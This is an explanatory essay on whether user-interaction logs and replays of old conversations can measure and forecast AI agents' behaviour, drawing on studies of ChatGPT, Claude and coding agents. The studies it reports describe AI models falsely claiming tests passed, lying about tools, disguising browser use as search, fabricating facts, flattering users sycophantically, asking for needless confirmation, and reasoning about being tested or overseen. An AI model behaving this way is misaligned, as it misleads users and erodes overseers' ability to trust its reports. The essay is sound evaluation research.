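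Researchers can separate the effect of position on clicks from that of relevance by showing the same item in different places. *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (2020) compared click rates for the same suggested answer in adjacent positions. Suppose 40% of people click on result X when it comes first and 24% when it comes second, and the figures for result Y are 30% and 18%. Moving either result from second place to first raises its clicks by two thirds, and X gets a third more clicks than Y in the same position. But if the log contains only searches in which Y came first, Y looks better, with 30% to X's 24%.

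The team could run a similar experiment on acceptance by showing randomly chosen users the same code change with either a confident or a hesitant closing message. If users accept the change more often with the confident message, acceptance partly measures the message's tone.

### Conversations in which the user's mood worsens

Users also react in ways that feedback buttons don't record. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI used worsening sentiment to look for faults in ChatGPT. LLM judges read past conversations from users whose settings allowed it and picked out the conversations in which the user's mood worsened. The judges checked whether ChatGPT had done anything wrong that might explain the change, and quoted their evidence. Models then grouped the problems into themes.

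The judges had no list of faults to look for. They found one conversation in which a user had felt a strong earthquake and ChatGPT, relying on outdated sources, insisted there was no evidence of a recent one in the area. In another, ChatGPT promised to work in the background and gave delivery times, then said after the user had waited for hours that it couldn't do the work. A third user made an ambiguous request for an Excel macro to delete some data and got one that deleted whole rows, with no backup. ChatGPT also ended eight consecutive messages to one user with the same offer of further help, a fault that can't be seen in any single message.

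Most of these faults are of recognisable kinds, so the achievement is finding them without specifying them first. Sheahan also reports some problems that users seemed not to notice. In one case, a user wanted help rewriting a message that asked someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The discovery was partly luck, because the judge flagged the conversation after wrongly attributing the distress in the drafted message to the user.

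Two findings give the method some support. Using only the conversations, the judges reproduced known differences between models, such as GPT-5's cooler tone and fewer untrue statements compared with GPT-4o. Conversations with worsening sentiment were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour. Sheahan doesn't give the underlying rates, and part of the doubling could come from bias in the judging, since an ordinary answer may look worse when the user is annoyed by it.

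Even if violations really were twice as common in conversations where sentiment worsens, worsening sentiment would be a poor measure of how common violations are. Suppose that sentiment worsens in 10,000 of 100,000 conversations, and that violations occur in 2% of those and in 1% of the rest. The first group then contains 200 violations and the second contains 900. A reader who starts with the first group has to read about 50 conversations to find each violation, instead of 100. But 98% of the conversations in that group contain no violation, and 82% of all violations are in the other group.

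The rate of worsening sentiment would barely change if violations became more common. With these numbers, sentiment worsens in about 18.2% of conversations with a violation and 9.9% of those without. If violations doubled from 1.1% of conversations to 2.2% and those two percentages held, the share of conversations with worsening sentiment would rise only from 10.0% to 10.1%. Unrelated changes in ChatGPT users' moods, such as from a slightly harder week at work, could have a bigger effect.

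### Users who approve of being misled

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations that could leave people with less control over their own beliefs and choices. They used Anthropic's Clio system to study 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They defined three kinds of "disempowerment potential":

- reality distortion, such as confirming a user's belief that the government is plotting against him
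- value judgement distortion, such as deciding for a user whether her partner is a bad person
- action distortion, such as scripting a user's messages to his girlfriend word for word

Severe potential for reality distortion was the most common of the three kinds, occurring in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 in the sample. Moderate or severe potential of any kind occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software.

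These figures depend on Claude Opus 4.5, which graded each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. Over 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since a judge that always answered "mild" would be within one level for every conversation except the severe ones. Sharma and colleagues say the results aren't precise estimates.

The researchers also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm had a higher share of thumbs-up than average, for all three kinds of harm. Where there were signs that the harm had happened, ratings depended on the kind. They were above average where users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, but well below average where users had acted or made judgements against their own values.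 The signs used to identify the latter cases often included regret ("it wasn't me").

The simplest explanation is that people rate a conversation based on what they know. Someone who regrets sending a message knows that something went wrong, but someone who now believes in a conspiracy thinks the conversation was useful. Approval therefore doesn't distinguish people whom Claude helped from people whom it misled. The pattern was consistent across topics, so topic doesn't seem to explain it. But each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more candid answer.

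### Emotional use of ChatGPT, measured three ways

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, had better means of checking a log signal than most researchers. The team from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab built classifiers to detect "affective cues", such as a user expressing affection or ChatGPT calling someone by a pet name. They ran these on over 3 million conversations and collected 4,076 survey responses from users. They also ran a randomized trial in which 981 people completed 28 days of use. Each participant was assigned to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice.

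Some of the measures agreed. Among about 400 users with both survey answers and classified conversations, those who considered ChatGPT a friend had more conversations with affective cues. Heavy users showed more cues both on the platform and in the trial. The heaviest users in the trial also reported becoming more emotionally dependent and socialising less. But participants chose how long to spend on ChatGPT beyond a daily minimum, so the trial can't establish that heavy use caused these changes. The correlation between time spent and change in socialising was −0.217, so time spent accounted for less than 5% of the variance.

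In a preliminary set of almost 400,000 platform conversations, most classifiers detected emotional cues three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. But when Phang and colleagues assigned people to voice or text, they found no clear evidence that voice produced more cues, and ChatGPT's own messages contained more of them in text. They suggest that people who want an emotional conversation choose voice. With only the logs, this pattern could be mistaken for evidence that talking aloud makes people emotional.

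Participants who were lonelier at the start of the trial showed more cues. There was no similar pattern for those who initially scored high on emotional dependence or problematic use, even though the classifiers include one for each. The cues are therefore easier to defend as a rough sign of loneliness than as a sign of dependence. However, both the survey and the trial's outcomes rely on self-reports, and the trial had no group without a chatbot.

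### Acceptance and pushback in coding sessions

For coding agents, the team can compare users' reactions with the code. In SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for known security weaknesses, on the project before and after each commit.

| Who wrote the committed code | Agent's code that survived into commits | New security findings per 1,000 added lines | Prompts in which users pushed back |
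|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, more than 99% of it | 65.0% | 0.47 | about 46% |
| Agent and human together | 55.9% | 0.15 | about 46% |
| Human only | not applicable | 0.12 | about 46% |

Users kept the most agent code in the sessions whose commits introduced the most security findings, and they didn't object more often in those sessions. They couldn't object to flaws they hadn't seen. The table shows that code survival is poor evidence of security. It doesn't prove that agents write worse code, because Semgrep's findings aren't confirmed vulnerabilities and people may use agents differently for different kinds of project.

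Pushback is also poor evidence of failure. Users objected often, but an LLM judge still gave 87.5% of sessions at least 50 out of 100 for success. People who read 100 of the sessions scored 88 of them that high. The most common type of user had a stable goal and carefully corrected details along the way. For such a user, a correction may just be the next instruction. A retry can mean either that the first attempt was useless or that it was promising enough to refine.

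### Estimates of time saved

METR (2026) tested whether transcripts could replace expensive trials of how much time agents save. An LLM judge read 5,305 transcripts from seven METR staff and estimated how long an experienced engineer working alone would have taken to produce the successful results. METR divided this estimate by the time the staff had spent, which it measured by counting ten-minute periods with at least one typed message. The ratio was between about 1.5 and 13, depending on the person.

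Users' reactions affect this estimate because the judge used them to decide what had succeeded. The judge was instructed to count it as success when a user said "looks good" or moved to a new topic without complaint. METR found that the judge tended to assume success even when a user quit, which an unhappy user might also do.

The judge's estimates correlated at 0.83 (on a logarithmic scale) with 34 human estimates, and were usually within a factor of two or three of them. For one person, the number of lines committed each day explained about 46% of the variation in estimated work. Both results are evidence that the judge can tell large jobs from small ones, but they are much weaker evidence of benefit, because an agent that writes unnecessary code increases both the lines committed and the estimated work. In one check, the person wouldn't have done 3.5 of 8 pieces of work without AI, and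 these made up almost half of the estimated time. Staff members' own estimates of their speed-up were also lower than the judge's. METR therefore treats its ratios as a soft upper limit and leaves a comparison with a randomized trial to later work. Epoch AI, a research organisation, says much the same about its own LLM-judged estimates.

Asking users isn't a reliable alternative. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) summarises an experiment in which 16 developers worked on 246 tasks. They estimated that AI had made them 20% more productive, but it had increased their completion time by 19%. The tools date from early 2025, so the slowdown may not apply to current agents, but the experiment still shows that people can badly misjudge their own speed. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) cites a study of 252 physicians, 86.5% of whom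 thought that AI had reduced their documentation time. Overall, perceiving a reduction was not associated with the measured change in that time.

How much people use an agent may also be a poor measure of how well it serves them, though they presumably wouldn't keep using something useless. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) compared agent use, measured in tokens (the units of text that a model processes), with commits for 404 engineers at the software company JetBrains over five weeks. When an engineer's token use doubled from one week to another, commits rose by only about 10%. Commits miss useful work such as research and planning, for which these engineers' colleagues also reported using agents. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that token use measures how much engineers work through agents, not the value of what they produce.

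### Which reactions support which claims

Each reaction is fairly good evidence for a modest claim. The last column lists a possible outside measure for testing the stronger claim people usually want to make.

| Reaction | Claim it can support | More ambitious claim | How to test that claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | The people who rated it liked or disliked it at the time | The answer was true and helped them | Check a random sample of answers, and ask the same users again a week later |
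| Specific complaint or regret | This fault may have occurred and deserves a look | The fault is common | Search for it in sessions without complaints |
| Retries and pushback | Users spent effort steering the agent | The agent failed | Have someone review the finished work |
| Accepted or unedited code | Users kept the code | The code is correct and secure | Run hidden tests and follow later repairs |
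| Worsening sentiment | These conversations are worth reading first | The agent misbehaves at a certain rate | Review random conversations, whatever the sentiment |
| Frequent use | People rely on the agent | The agent makes them more productive | Randomly assign access and measure the results |

### Correcting a biased signal

Defenders of these signals can answer much of this criticism by pointing out that a biased signal can still be useful if someone measures the bias and corrects for it.

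*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) illustrates this with an invented student who wants to know whether a plainer writing style improves an AI tool's feedback. An LLM judge scores 60 outputs in each style, but it favours long answers, and the plain ones are shorter. The student therefore scores a random 15 outputs in each style by hand, without knowing which style each one has. A method called prediction-powered inference uses these to correct the judge's averages. In its simplest form:

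corrected average = signal's average over everything + average of (careful label − signal) over the labelled sample

The team could do the same with complaints. Suppose users didn't complain in 90% of B's 10,000 sessions. The team has developers check the work from a random 400 of the 10,000. They find that the work was sound in 70% of the sample and that 88% of the sample had no complaint. The corrected estimate of the share of sessions with sound work is 90% + (70% − 88%), or 72%.

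Complaints improve the estimate more when they closely track the quality of the work. Suppose that 80 of the 400 checked sessions had bad work and no complaint, and eight had sound work and a complaint. The 95% margin of error is then about 4.3 percentage points, compared with 4.5 from the 400 checks alone. The correction can remove the bias, but complaint data from the other 9,600 sessions add almost no precision. If complaints and quality had disagreed in only 20 of the 400, the margin would be under 2.5 points.

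As when validating an LLM judge, the team needs a random sample that includes sessions without complaints, and a separate correction for each agent.

The choice of outside measure matters just as much. *Evolving with AI* (2026) compared developers' opinions with the number of characters they typed, which is a poor measure of productivity when an assistant types for them. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026) chose a better measure for its purpose, comparing a judge's scores for 60 sales conversations with whether the customer bought anything. Some scores predicted sales, but the judge rated AI conversations more highly even though the AI performed worse. A company that wants to sell more could reasonably correct its judge against purchases. To find out whether it had served its customers well, it would also need to know whether they were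 later glad they had bought the product.

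## Can logs from one model predict how the next will behave?

Suppose the company plans to replace the language model inside agent B. The team has 10,000 sessions from the old model and none from the new one, and it wants to know how often the new model will claim that tests passed when it hasn't run any. Scoring the old sessions again won't answer this, because they don't show what the new model would have done in the same situations.

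### Reweighting the old responses

One method keeps the old responses but changes how much each of them counts. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of that field, calls the general task off-policy evaluation, which means using data from one decision-maker to estimate how well another would do. The standard tool is importance sampling. A response that the new model is twice as likely to write as the old one counts double, and a response that it is half as likely to write counts half:

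estimated rate = mean of (outcome × new model's probability of the response / old model's probability of the response)

The outcome is 1 if the response is a false report and 0 otherwise. The team can compute the probability that the new model assigns to a piece of text without having the model write anything.

Suppose that when tests can't run, the old model bluffs 10% of the time and the new model would bluff 30%. In 1,000 such sessions, the old model bluffs about 100 times. Each bluff counts three times because the new model is three times as likely to bluff, so the estimate is 300 / 1,000, or 30%, which matches the new model's actual rate.

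Now suppose the old model bluffs only 0.1% of the time. Each bluff then counts 300 times, and a log of 1,000 sessions contains one on average. If the log contains one, the estimate is still 30%. But the log has a 37% chance of containing none, which gives an estimate of 0%, and an 18% chance of containing two, which gives 60%. The average over many such logs would be right, but the team has only one log. If the old model never bluffs, the estimate is zero whatever the new model does, so the method can't detect a fault that only the new model has.

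Long responses make this much worse. A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the ratio between two models' probabilities is a product too. Suppose the new model's probability for each token typically differs from the old model's by about 10%, independently of the other tokens. The log's effective sample size is roughly the number of responses divided by the average squared weight, which here is 1.01 to the power of the number of tokens. For 500-token responses, the average squared weight is about 145, so 10,000 responses are equivalent to about 69. For 1,000-token responses, it is about 21,000, so the same log is equivalent to less than one response.

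*VESPO* (2026), a paper on training language models, reports that the variance of these weights generally grows exponentially with sequence length. It also examines a common remedy, replacing the product with the geometric mean of the token ratios, which keeps the weights moderate but introduces a bias that depends on length. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) describes the same exponential growth as the number of decisions in a sequence increases. This is a problem when the logs come from coding agents that make dozens of tool calls per session.

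Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested reweighting on 4,961 real chatbot prompts. They compared five configurations of a chatbot, one of them deliberately unhelpful, and measured how often each method ranked a pair of configurations correctly. Guessing would rank 50% of pairs correctly, but a common form of reweighting ranked only 38% correctly. Smoothing the weights so that a few responses no longer dominated raised the effective sample from under 1% of the log to over 80%, but the method still ranked only 47% of pairs correctly.

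Smoothing didn't help because the old configuration rarely wrote the kind of response that the new ones usually write. Landesberg and Narayan prove that the standard error can't fall below a floor proportional to α/√(βn), where α is the share of the new model's responses that belong to some typical kind, β is the old model's share of that kind, and n is the size of the log. If that kind makes up 90% of the new model's responses but only 1% of the old model's, the team needs 90 times as many sessions to reach the same floor as it would if the old model's share were also 90%. Even for a copy of the same configuration, where the weights should all have been 1, the computed probabilities were so unreliable that the log was only as informative as one 26% of its size.

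When Landesberg and Narayan had each configuration write new responses and graded those with a corrected LLM judge, they ranked 94% of pairs correctly. GPT-5's grades determined the correct order, so the result shows agreement with a stronger judge, not with users. Still, it makes sense to abandon reweighting in most such cases, because it was designed for situations in which nobody can try out the new decision-maker, and a language model can easily answer an old message. Landesberg and Narayan think reweighting may still work for short outputs, nearly identical models or a choice between a few tools.

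### Replaying old conversations with the new model

Williams and colleagues call their version of replay evaluation Deployment Simulation, and used it to forecast how often three successive ChatGPT models would misbehave:

1. They drew user messages at random from conversations with the previous model, kept everything up to each message and deleted the rest.
2. The new model wrote the next response.
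3. An automated audit searched the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that weren't yet on OpenAI's list.
4. GPT-5 Thinking graded each response for 20 known kinds, such as hateful content and lying about tools. The resulting rates were the forecasts.
5. After the release, the same graders scored real conversations with the new model.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It left out conversations from business customers, programmers using the API and users who hadn't agreed to let OpenAI use their data to improve models. It also left out temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so its forecasts don't cover any of these.

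The last step tests what psychologists call predictive validity, or how well a score forecasts an outcome measured later. Williams and colleagues registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered revised forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use the revised forecasts, so they were blind to the outcomes but not made entirely in advance. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

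The table gives some of the rates for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 responses.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Claiming to have completed a task without doing so | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Presenting facts it had reason to think false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
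| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly forecast that lying about tools would triple, which nobody could have worked out from GPT-5.2's rate. It also forecast that fabricated facts would halve, but they became more common.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives a median error factor of 1.5 across the releases. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or about 6.7. For kinds of forbidden content whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation forecasts correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's existing test, which reuses prompts that made earlier models misbehave, got 7 of the 13 right. Three of its six misses concerned extremist content, for which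 it had recorded no failures by any of the models and so predicted no change. On the other ten cases, the simulation forecasts got nine right and the existing test seven. Nine of the 13 cases came from the retrospective forecasts.

The assumption that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one is harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, its median error factor, calculated from the published rates, is about 1.5, the same as the simulation's. Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would be more accurate, but the data didn't support it (p = 0.66). The simulation had the smaller error for 8 of the 11 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. Forecasts are most useful for rates that change a lot, but a developer doesn't know before the release which rates will.

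The comparison also depends on the graders. If the grader, GPT-5 Thinking, misses half of all false claims about completed work in both the simulation and real conversations, both measured rates will be half the true rates, and the forecast can still look perfect. An accurate forecast is evidence that the simulation resembles deployment, but not that the grader measures honesty.

### The fault it found and the fault it missed

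The browser fault in the table, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking, first appeared with GPT-5.1, and nobody had thought to look for it. Williams and colleagues later found the fault when they audited a simulation of GPT-5.1, so their method would have caught it before release. They know of no other new kind of misalignment in ChatGPT over the period, and the audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found none. But that audit can rule out new faults that occur more often than about 3 in 100,000 only if it never misses a fault that occurs at least ten times in 700,000 conversations. The only evidence for that assumption is that the method found calculator hacking, which was fairly common.

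The same fault produced the largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4, with a true rate 21 times the forecast. To find out why, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Because the model and the conversations were the same, any difference between the replayed rates and the real ones had to come from the simulation or from chance. The simulation accounted for most of the largest errors, and without its effect the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that software differences between the simulation and the live service caused the problem, and say they have since fixed them.

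The method also can't measure very rare events. OpenAI puts the limit in these experiments at about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays, so developers still need tests that deliberately provoke such failures.

Outsiders can run a weaker version without access to OpenAI's logs. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error factor was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That may be accurate enough to spot a common fault, though they tested only OpenAI's models.

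### Simulating the tools

A coding agent usually needs tools for its next response, whereas a chatbot may not. If the new model replays a logged coding session and runs the tests, it needs an environment that returns the results. The repository may no longer exist as it was during the original session, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the team wants to forecast.

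Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tool results in about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff used the company's coding agent. They gave the simulating model the original session, the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only access to network services. A separate model then saw a real ending and a simulated one for each session and tried to identify the real one. It mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time without these resources and 49.5% of the time with all of them, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

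However, a simulated result can be realistic and still wrong. If the new model edits the code differently from the old one and the simulator invents a plausible passing test, the model can report that result accurately, but nobody knows whether the code works. This matters less for judging honesty, because the team only needs to compare the agent's report with what the agent saw. GPT-5.4's rates of misbehaviour in the simulation were close to its real ones, which is encouraging, but the model was already in use, so the comparison doesn't test a forecast about a new one.

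### Do models recognise a replay as a test?

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Williams and colleagues looked for this recognition in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked separate copies of the model whether a conversation came from real use or a test. They searched the model's written reasoning for signs that it thought someone was testing its alignment. They also searched for what they call metagaming, which is any reasoning about how someone would oversee or grade the model.

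| | Real conversations | Replays | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Reasoning about oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

Conventional tests were easy to recognise, often from their format, such as exam-style questions. The replays were taken for tests about as often as real conversations were, which is probably the method's clearest advantage.

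But GPT-5.2 was replaying its own conversations. In a forecast, the new model reads a history that a different model wrote, and it might detect that the earlier replies differ from its own. The experiment doesn't test whether this happens. The two measures that rely on written reasoning would also miss cases where a model recognised the test but didn't mention it in its reasoning.

### Replaying only the moments where something went wrong

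Deployment Simulation draws conversations at random, so most replays contain nothing of interest. A developer who wants to know whether a new model has a particular fault can instead replay the moments when an older model showed it. *TraceDance* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from ByteDance and the University of Illinois Chicago that does this automatically. The paper cites Deployment Simulation and LURE as precedents. LURE is a set of replay evaluations that Ivanov and Africa designed to make models less aware of being tested.

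To use TraceDance, a developer describes a fault in ordinary language. TraceDance writes or reuses a small program that searches the traces for likely cases, and a cheap language model checks each one. TraceDance then cuts the trace just before the fault. If the fault is a false claim about tests, for example, it keeps the work and tool results but removes the claim. A new model writes the next turn, and three LLM judges score it from 0 to 5 on a rubric for that fault. An average of 4 or more is a pass.

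Min and colleagues used 252,557 sessions from two agents, Claude Code for programming and OpenClaw for general tasks, running mostly on ByteDance's own Doubao models. TraceDance fulfilled 102 of the 107 requests it should have been able to fulfil, and correctly turned down 32 others. Five of the fulfilled requests produced two benchmarks each, making 107 benchmarks with 4,125 instances in total.

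Human annotators then checked a sample of 100 instances. In 84 of them, both annotators confirmed that the original agent had shown the fault. On those 84, the judges' pass or fail verdicts matched the annotators' verdicts in 81.0% of cases. A judge that failed every response would have matched them in 83.3%, because the annotators failed most responses. Cohen's kappa was 0.40 between the judges and the annotators, compared with 0.31 between the two annotators. The judges were also more lenient than the annotators, who passed fewer than half of the responses that the judges passed. The low kappa between annotators suggests that the rubrics leave a lot to interpretation, and the annotators' most common complaint was about unclear boundaries between adjacent scores.

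The search program also misses some forms of a fault. For two of the three faults Min and colleagues checked, it found only 63% and 76% of the cases that a model found by reading sessions directly.

### Why a 26.7% pass rate is not a 73.3% failure rate

Nine models passed 26.7% of the time on average. Every test instance comes from a moment at which an earlier model had already failed, so this result doesn't imply that the nine models would misbehave in 73.3% of real sessions.

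Suppose B's old model makes a false claim about tests in 100 of 10,000 sessions, and the team turns 50 of those moments into a benchmark. If the new model fails at 35 of the 50, the team still doesn't know how it would behave in the other 9,900 sessions. The team also can't conclude that the failure rate has fallen from 100% to 70%, because the old model's rate is 100% only because the team chose moments where it had failed. The old model would probably pass some of them on a replay, since its failures were partly due to chance.

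The pass mark lowers the rate further. Min and colleagues found that 57.0% of failed responses avoided the fault but didn't meet every requirement in the rubric. Another 38.1% showed the fault, and the rest were unclear. Since 73.3% of responses failed, the models repeated the fault in roughly 28% of all responses (0.733 × 0.381).

The results are more useful for comparing models, since all nine were tested on the same moments. The table shows pass rates for four of the models by type of decision.

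| Model | Overall | Choosing an action | Responding to a failure | Making a claim about the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.5% | 31.5% | 37.3% | 30.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.3% | 30.8% | 32.1% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.2% | 27.8% | 23.2% | 32.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 23.3% | 26.5% | 25.3% | 14.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol ranked first of nine models on claims and last on responding to failures. On instances testing whether a model claims that tests passed without running them, it passed 60.2% of the time, and no other model passed more than 39.5%. Kimi K3 did much worse than Claude Opus 4.8 overall, but when an error message stated the fix, Kimi K3 passed 57.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for Opus. A team that cares about honest reports would therefore choose a different model from a team that goes by the overall score.

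Some of these reversals may reflect working style. In one instance, the fix given in an error message was to install a package in a separate environment. Kimi K3 did so immediately and passed. Opus first checked whether the package was already available, and failed. It might have applied the fix on its next turn, but nobody graded that turn.

### A history the new model didn't make

Every replay starts from a history that the old model helped to produce. Suppose B's old model detected a missing package early in a session but didn't install it. The tests then can't run, and the new model has to either report this in the closing message or hide it. The replay can't show that a more careful model would have installed the package and avoided this choice, or that a more careless one might have deleted something ten steps earlier.

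The user's messages also respond to the old model. A developer who has caught two false reports from the old model may write "did you really run them?", which gives a new model reading the log a strong hint to be honest. If he had used the new model from the start, he might have had no reason to ask.

The evidence so far suggests that inherited histories aren't always a serious problem. Williams and colleagues attribute an error factor of up to 2.5 to the choice of conversations, which is small next to the errors from their software. Min and colleagues worried that histories from Doubao models might be especially hard for a newer Doubao model, but they found no clear sign of this and could rule out a disadvantage of more than about three percentage points. However, Williams and colleagues studied neighbouring models from one company, and they warn against assuming that their result would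 hold for a model with substantially new abilities or tools, which people would use for different work.

Grading only the next turn is a bigger limitation for agents than for chatbots. Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns of conversation. But in TraceDance, responses that began by writing a to-do list passed 4.6% of the time, compared with 30.8% for other responses to the same instances. Of the to-do list responses, 91% called no other tool, so the test could not measure whether the model would carry out the plan.

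Before relying on a replay, the team could have B's old model replay its own sessions and check that it makes false claims about as often as it did in the log. If the rates differ much, the simulation is inaccurate, and a forecast for the new model would be too.

### Rebuilding the whole task

The team can avoid inherited histories by giving the new model only the user's first request and letting it do all the work. *REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi et al., 2026) describes how Meta does this with requests from its own developers. Meta takes sessions in which one request led to one accepted change, undoes that change in the current code, and looks for tests that fail without it. A new agent then gets the developer's exact words and the real tools, and succeeds if those tests pass. Language models help select the requests and the tests, but no LLM judge scores the result.

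Five models solved between 42.9% and 58.2% of the 132 tasks. The top three scored within about one percentage point of each other, which is less than the variation between repeated runs, so Jha and colleagues advise against using these scores to choose among them.

These percentages aren't deployment rates either, but the selection bias is the opposite of TraceDance's. Every task comes from a session that ended in a change the developers accepted, so requests the old agent failed to complete are missing. The tasks also exclude long exchanges and anything that tests can't check, such as explaining code, which was the most common specific request in SWE-chat. Filtering reduced tens of thousands of candidate changes to 132 tasks. Meta also has to keep replacing the tasks because its old tools expire and its code keeps changing, so scores from different months may not be comparable.

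The tests don't check the closing message, but the team could compare it with the agent's tool calls, because the agent does all the work itself in a rebuilt task. This would show both whether the new model runs the tests and whether it reports on them honestly. A replay that starts just before the closing message can't show both.

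## What changes when a log signal is used to make decisions?

Suppose the company releases B because it makes false claims about tests less often than A does. The company's engineers then get a bonus whenever the rate of false claims falls, and they train B's next version on sessions that users rated well. Both the false-claim rate and the user ratings now influence the behaviour they were supposed to measure. Testing specialists have disagreed for decades about whether such effects are relevant to a score's validity.

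### Do consequences belong to validity?

Messick thought that harm from using a test counts against its validity when the harm arises because the score misses part of the attribute being measured or picks up something else. If a sound algebra test shows that pupils at one school know little algebra, and the school suffers for it, he would call that a problem of social policy and not a fault in the test.

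In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Cizek retells an experiment that illustrates the second flaw. Men and women packed golf balls from an assembly line that stood very close to them. The men, who had longer arms on average, were too cramped to work fast and failed more often, so the test of "packing speed" was partly measuring arm length.

Cizek nevertheless treats the effects of using a score as a separate question from its validity. W. James Popham did the same in his 1997 article *Consequential Validity: Right Concern—Wrong Concept*, as do Borsboom and colleagues. Under their causal definition, calling a test valid doesn't imply that it is free of bias.

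Cizek distinguishes what a score means from whether anyone should use it for a given purpose. Suppose a state requires students to pass a biology exam to graduate, and more students drop out as a result. That may be a good reason to abandon the requirement, but it isn't evidence that the exam covers the wrong biology. Good evidence on one question can't make up for missing evidence on the other, and Cizek says nobody has produced the single judgement on both questions that Messick asked for. He would study the effects of use with the methods of programme evaluation, such as cost-benefit analysis and identifying the people affected.

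In 1997 and again later, Lorrie Shepard defended counting consequences as part of validity. Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, recalls a 1972 case in which a Californian court stopped schools from using IQ tests to place black children in special classes. The schools were using the tests to decide which children couldn't benefit from ordinary lessons. The tests weren't valid for that use, though she allows that they might have been valid measures of intelligence in some other context. As Shepard reads its 1982 report, a National Research Council panel went further, holding that no test could be valid for placing children in the special classes if those classes didn't help them.

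She also points out that judges and parents take "valid" to mean adequate for its purpose. Specialists taught them to rely on the word, so in her view narrowing it now would be a "bait-and-switch". She excludes a test's price from validity but includes problems such as unfamiliar software hiding how well pupils can write. She thinks Cizek should look for the missing combined judgement in a programme of research rather than a single publication.

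For someone evaluating an AI system, the choice between Cizek's and Shepard's views mostly determines who must collect which evidence and what "validated" means in a release document. On Cizek's view, the evaluator of agent B can certify that the rate measures false test claims accurately and leave someone else to justify the release. On Shepard's view, she can't call the rate valid for choosing agents until she has evidence that choosing by it gives users more accurate reports. Both Cizek and Shepard would want that evidence before the release. The risk with Cizek's division of the work is that nobody justifies the release and managers assume the certificate covers that too.

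On either view, the evaluator's job includes studying the effects of using a score when they bear on what the score means. Cizek accepts that such effects sometimes reveal a score's meaning, as with the golf balls, but calls these cases rare. They are unlikely to be rare in AI, because a company can train its next model on a signal soon after it starts collecting it. If that training changes what the signal measures, it changes what the score means, which Cizek also treats as a matter of validity.

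### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it too eager to please. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's account of how this happened.

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover things like whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to make better use of memory and fresher data.

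The company ran several checks before the release.

| Check | Result | Why it missed the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations on fixed datasets | Generally good | They weren't broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy |
| A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model | Those users seemed to like it | It lacked signals that would have shown sycophancy in enough detail |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said the model "felt" slightly off | They didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style |
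| Safety evaluations | The account reports no warning from them | They mostly covered direct harm by malicious users |

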